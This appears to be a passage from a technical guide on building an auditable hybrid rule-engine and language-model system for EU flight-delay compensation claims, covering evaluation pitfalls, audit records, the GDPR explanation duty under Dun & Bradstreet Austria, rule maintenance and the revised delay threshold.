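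To weigh errors by harm, the office can estimate how much money passengers lose. If the 13 passengers whose sums were too low because of reading and wording errors each lost 400 euros, and the 8 with a stopover each lost 150, the total loss is 6,400 euros, or 6.40 euros per claim. A sum that is too high leads to a pointless argument between the passenger and the airline, a harm that is harder to express in euros but usually less serious.

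The cost per decided case is based on a total of 1,250 euros, assuming 5 cents of model calls for each claim and 20 euros of staff time for each undecided one. An office that counted only the model calls would report 5 cents and leave out the staff time, which makes up 96 percent of the total.

Measuring agreement across repeated runs requires fresh model calls. If FrameX replayed its stored answers instead, the measured agreement would be 100 percent whatever the model did. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that always confuses departure with arrival gives the same wrong answer every time. The repeated runs are still useful, because a staff member can start with the 35 claims whose results varied.

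With 35 wrong letters in 1,000 claims, the true error rate could be between about 2.5 and 4.8 percent, provided future claims resemble the old ones. After correcting the stopover rule, the office should test it on new claims with stopovers, because it found the fault using the old ones.

### Five failure patterns

Handschuh and colleagues describe five faulty designs that pass review because each resembles a sound one. They found most of these designs while judging hackathon projects.

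A *silent rule override* is code outside the rules that changes a value before the rules receive it. Suppose a programmer notices that one airline writes "5:50" for 5:50 p.m., and makes the host add twelve hours to every arrival time before noon. This corrects the times from that airline's letters but puts the wrong arrival time in the claim of anyone who landed at 5:50 a.m. The proof trace contains the altered time but not the step that altered it. The correction belongs in a rule that reads the model's original answer, so that the step appears in the trace.

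In *circular evaluation*, the expected answers come from the model, prompt or developer under test, or someone picks the criteria after seeing the results. The office would make this mistake if it let its reading model fill in the answers for the 1,000 claims and had staff correct only those that looked odd. The Heidelberg study of lung scans had a milder version of the problem, since whatever the extractor had accepted stayed in the reference answers. Handschuh and colleagues recommend fixing the cases, answers and criteria before the first model call. Answers take the least work to produce when they are true by construction, for example when an engineer plants a known fault in a letter and counts how often the system finds it.

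A model that checks its own letter is a *self-judge*. If it treats "up to 400 euros" as equivalent to "400 euros" when writing, it will probably also approve the phrase when checking. Using a different model as the judge helps, but model judges have other weaknesses. Handschuh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which a strong model agreed with human verdicts about as well as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers being compared, the model's verdict stayed the same in only about two-thirds of cases. A rule can require the comparison to be run in both orders and accept the verdict only if the results agree.

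A *prose policy*, which exists only in a prompt, can be lost during maintenance. Suppose the writing prompt contains the line "Never advise a passenger to accept a voucher worth less than the sum owed." Months later, an engineer shortens the prompt and deletes that line. The rule tests still pass because no rule has changed, and the office discovers the problem only when a passenger accepts the 150-euro voucher.

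A *decorative check* runs and stores a result that nothing uses. For example, the host might compare the airline's figure for the delay with the passenger's and record "conflict" in a field that no rule reads. An engineer can find such fields in a diagram of the rule base by looking for values with no arrow leading out of them. The engineer can also make each check fail on purpose. If forging a quotation in a letter doesn't change the decision, the quotation check is decorative.

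### The audit record

If the airline disputes the 400 euros a year later, the office has to show how it got there. For the arrival time, the audit record could contain:

```
source         airline's letter of 24 November 2026
quote          "arrived at 17:50"
value          actual_arrival = 12 November 2026, 17:50
model          name, exact version, date of the call
prompt         "read_letter", version 6, full text
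rule version   flight rules, version 3, with the name of
               the lawyer who adopted it and the date
proof trace    delay = 220 minutes -> long delay -> 400 euros
```

The source, the quote, the rules and the proof trace explain the decision. The airline can dispute any of them, and if it proves that the plane arrived at 16:50, the engine can recalculate the result from the corrected time.

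The model version and the prompt only record a call. They show which program produced "17:50" and what input it received, but not why it returned that value rather than another time in the letter. Any reasoning the model wrote down is also only a record and doesn't establish why. The quote makes up for this because a person can compare it with the value without knowing anything about the model.

The record of the call is still useful for correcting errors. If the office discovers that one model version often confused departure and arrival times, it can find and recheck every claim that version read.

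Keeping everything conflicts with data protection because the letters contain personal details. FrameX has a tool that deletes every stored model answer containing a given text. Once those answers are deleted, nobody can replay the run without calling the model again, so the office should decide in advance how long a claim can remain open to dispute.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated the customer's credit as too poor in an automated assessment.

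The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result.

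A company can't withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), the company must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests of both sides. The customer does not necessarily get to see the algorithm.

A hybrid system can meet this standard more easily than a model alone, but not by printing its full proof trace, which is close to the step-by-step description that the Court found insufficient. The short reasons in the passenger's letter fit the standard better, and they describe the procedure the engine followed. A model alone can write equally clear reasons, but the office could not show that they were the ones "actually applied". For the reading step, even the hybrid's explanation can include only the passage and the value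 taken from it.

Changing one fact and rerunning the engine can also produce the comparison the Court suggested. With a delay of 179 minutes, the airline would owe nothing. For a flight of 1,500 km, it would owe 250 euros. With a hidden defect instead of a worn pump, the result would be "unknown".

The advice office may not fall under this duty, which covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The office only gives advice, and a staff member reads every letter. An airline that used the same system to reject claims automatically would be much closer to the Austrian case. Adding a person's signature at the end may not be enough to avoid the duty, because the Court held in SCHUFA Holding (2023) that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

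### XCON and the cost of maintenance

XCON is the classic example of a rule base that needed constant work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to check customers' orders for missing parts and work out how to fit the components together. It went into use in 1980 with about 750 rules and had about 3,300 by the end of 1983. By 1987 it had more than 6,000, and its maintainers estimated that roughly half of the rules changed every year.

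That is around 3,000 changes a year, or 12 every working day. Most were unavoidable because the company kept bringing out new products. The effects of a change also became harder to predict as the rule base grew, so the team rebuilt XCON using a method that specified where each kind of rule belonged. The company still considered the system a success and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

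The cost of maintaining the rules depends less on how many there are than on how often they change. If each change costs 100 euros to write, test and approve, 3,000 changes a year cost 300,000 euros. An advice office with 60 rules, three of which change in a typical year, would pay 300 euros. Some rules rarely change. For example, the sums for flight compensation have stayed the same since 2004.

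### After a new model version

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. Because the system stores its model answers, the office can repeat many of these tests without calling a model:

| Change | Stored answers are enough for | Fresh calls are needed for |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected or amended rule | the decisions on all old claims | new fields, and letters whose content changes |
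| A new reading model or prompt | nothing | reading every test document |
| A new writing model or prompt | reading and decisions | writing the letters |

When the reading model changes, the totals can hide a lot. Suppose the number of wrong letters falls from 35 to 30. The new model may have corrected 17 letters and spoiled 12 that used to be right. With $b$ letters corrected and $c$ spoiled, a simple test of whether the improvement is real is

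$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{17-12}{\sqrt{29}} \approx 0.9$$

A value below about 2 could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the new model is better. The 12 spoiled letters are worth examining either way. If most of them wrongly state that the passenger is due nothing, the office should keep the old model for now. Handschuh and colleagues check drafted rules with a tool that reports newly failing and newly passing cases separately, which would be useful here too.

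An office can't always keep its old model, because companies that offer models over the internet eventually withdraw old versions. An office that runs an open model on its own computers can choose when to switch. Other offices should have the test claims ready before the provider announces a withdrawal date.

### The delay threshold and the 400 euros

The passenger would have had no claim under a revision of the EU regulation that the member states proposed in June 2025. Compensation would have been due only after delays of four to six hours, depending on the distance, according to AvioNews' *European Parliament stands behind air passenger rights*. This flight was 220 minutes late, 20 minutes short of the lowest limit.

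The European Parliament voted 632 to 15 in January 2026 to keep the limit at three hours. The Straits Times' *EU countries agree to maintain compensation paid to passengers for flight delays* (2026) reported that the member states conceded on 12 June. By then, 13 years had passed since the Commission's first proposal, which Euronews' *Air passenger rights reform* (2026) dates to 2013.

As of December 2026 the old rules still apply, as UnserTirol24 confirms, so the 400 euros survive. They would survive under the new text too:

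| Version | Threshold | 220 minutes late | Exactly 180 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon, for flights before 23 October 2027 | three hours or more | 400 euros | 400 euros |
| Member states' proposal of 2025, never adopted | four hours at the least | nothing | nothing |
| Revised regulation, from 23 October 2027 | more than three hours | 400 euros | nothing |

An office that had added the 2025 proposal to its rule base as the coming law would have had to remove it. Storing a proposal as a separate version with no start date is safer. The office can then run old claims through that version to estimate the proposal's effect, while still deciding live claims under the current rules.

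For the adopted change, the engine needs both thresholds:

```
rule delay_threshold_old     Sturgeon (2009)
  if   flight_date < 2027-10-23
  and  delay_min >= 180
  then long_delay = true

rule delay_threshold_new     Article 6(4), as revised
  if   flight_date >= 2027-10-23
  and  delay_min > 180
  then long_delay = true
```

The rules use the date of the flight, not the date the office handles the claim. If the passenger waits until 2028 to complain about this flight, Sturgeon still applies. The office runs its seven boundary tests twice, once with a flight date before the change and once with a date after it. Only the result for exactly 180 minutes should differ. If any other result differs, the new rule has introduced an error.

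The delay threshold also appears in text, so correcting it in the rule is not enough. The rule's stored explanation reads "Passengers can claim compensation from a delay of three hours", which will be wrong for new flights. The writing model may also have learned from 2025 news reports that the limit is four hours, so some test letters should cover delays between three and four hours.

Other changes in the revised regulation affect the reading step. If the airline rescheduled the flight less than 14 days before departure, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Joint text approved by the Conciliation Committee* (2026) normally counts the delay from the arrival time on the ticket issued at booking. Suppose the ticket gave 13:50 and the airline moved the arrival to 14:10 a week before the flight. The delay would then be 240 minutes, although the airline's letter supports only 220.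 The office will have to ask for the ticket and add a field for its arrival time. The same text lists hidden defects as extraordinary only if the manufacturer or an authority revealed them, so the office will also need a field beside "hidden_defect" for who revealed the defect.

The Council of the EU also gives passengers nine months from the date of departure to request compensation. If that limit already applied to this flight, the passenger would have to claim by 12 August 2027. The rule base has no field for the claim date, so the engine would award 400 euros even to a passenger who had missed the deadline.

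The airline will have 30 days to pay or justify a refusal. The checks can't translate a sentence such as "The airline has to pay within 14 days" today, but it will contradict a rule once the office has coded that deadline. The start date alone doesn't settle which version applies to a flight that takes off late on 22 October 2027 and lands after midnight, so the engine should return "unknown" for it until a lawyer has decided.
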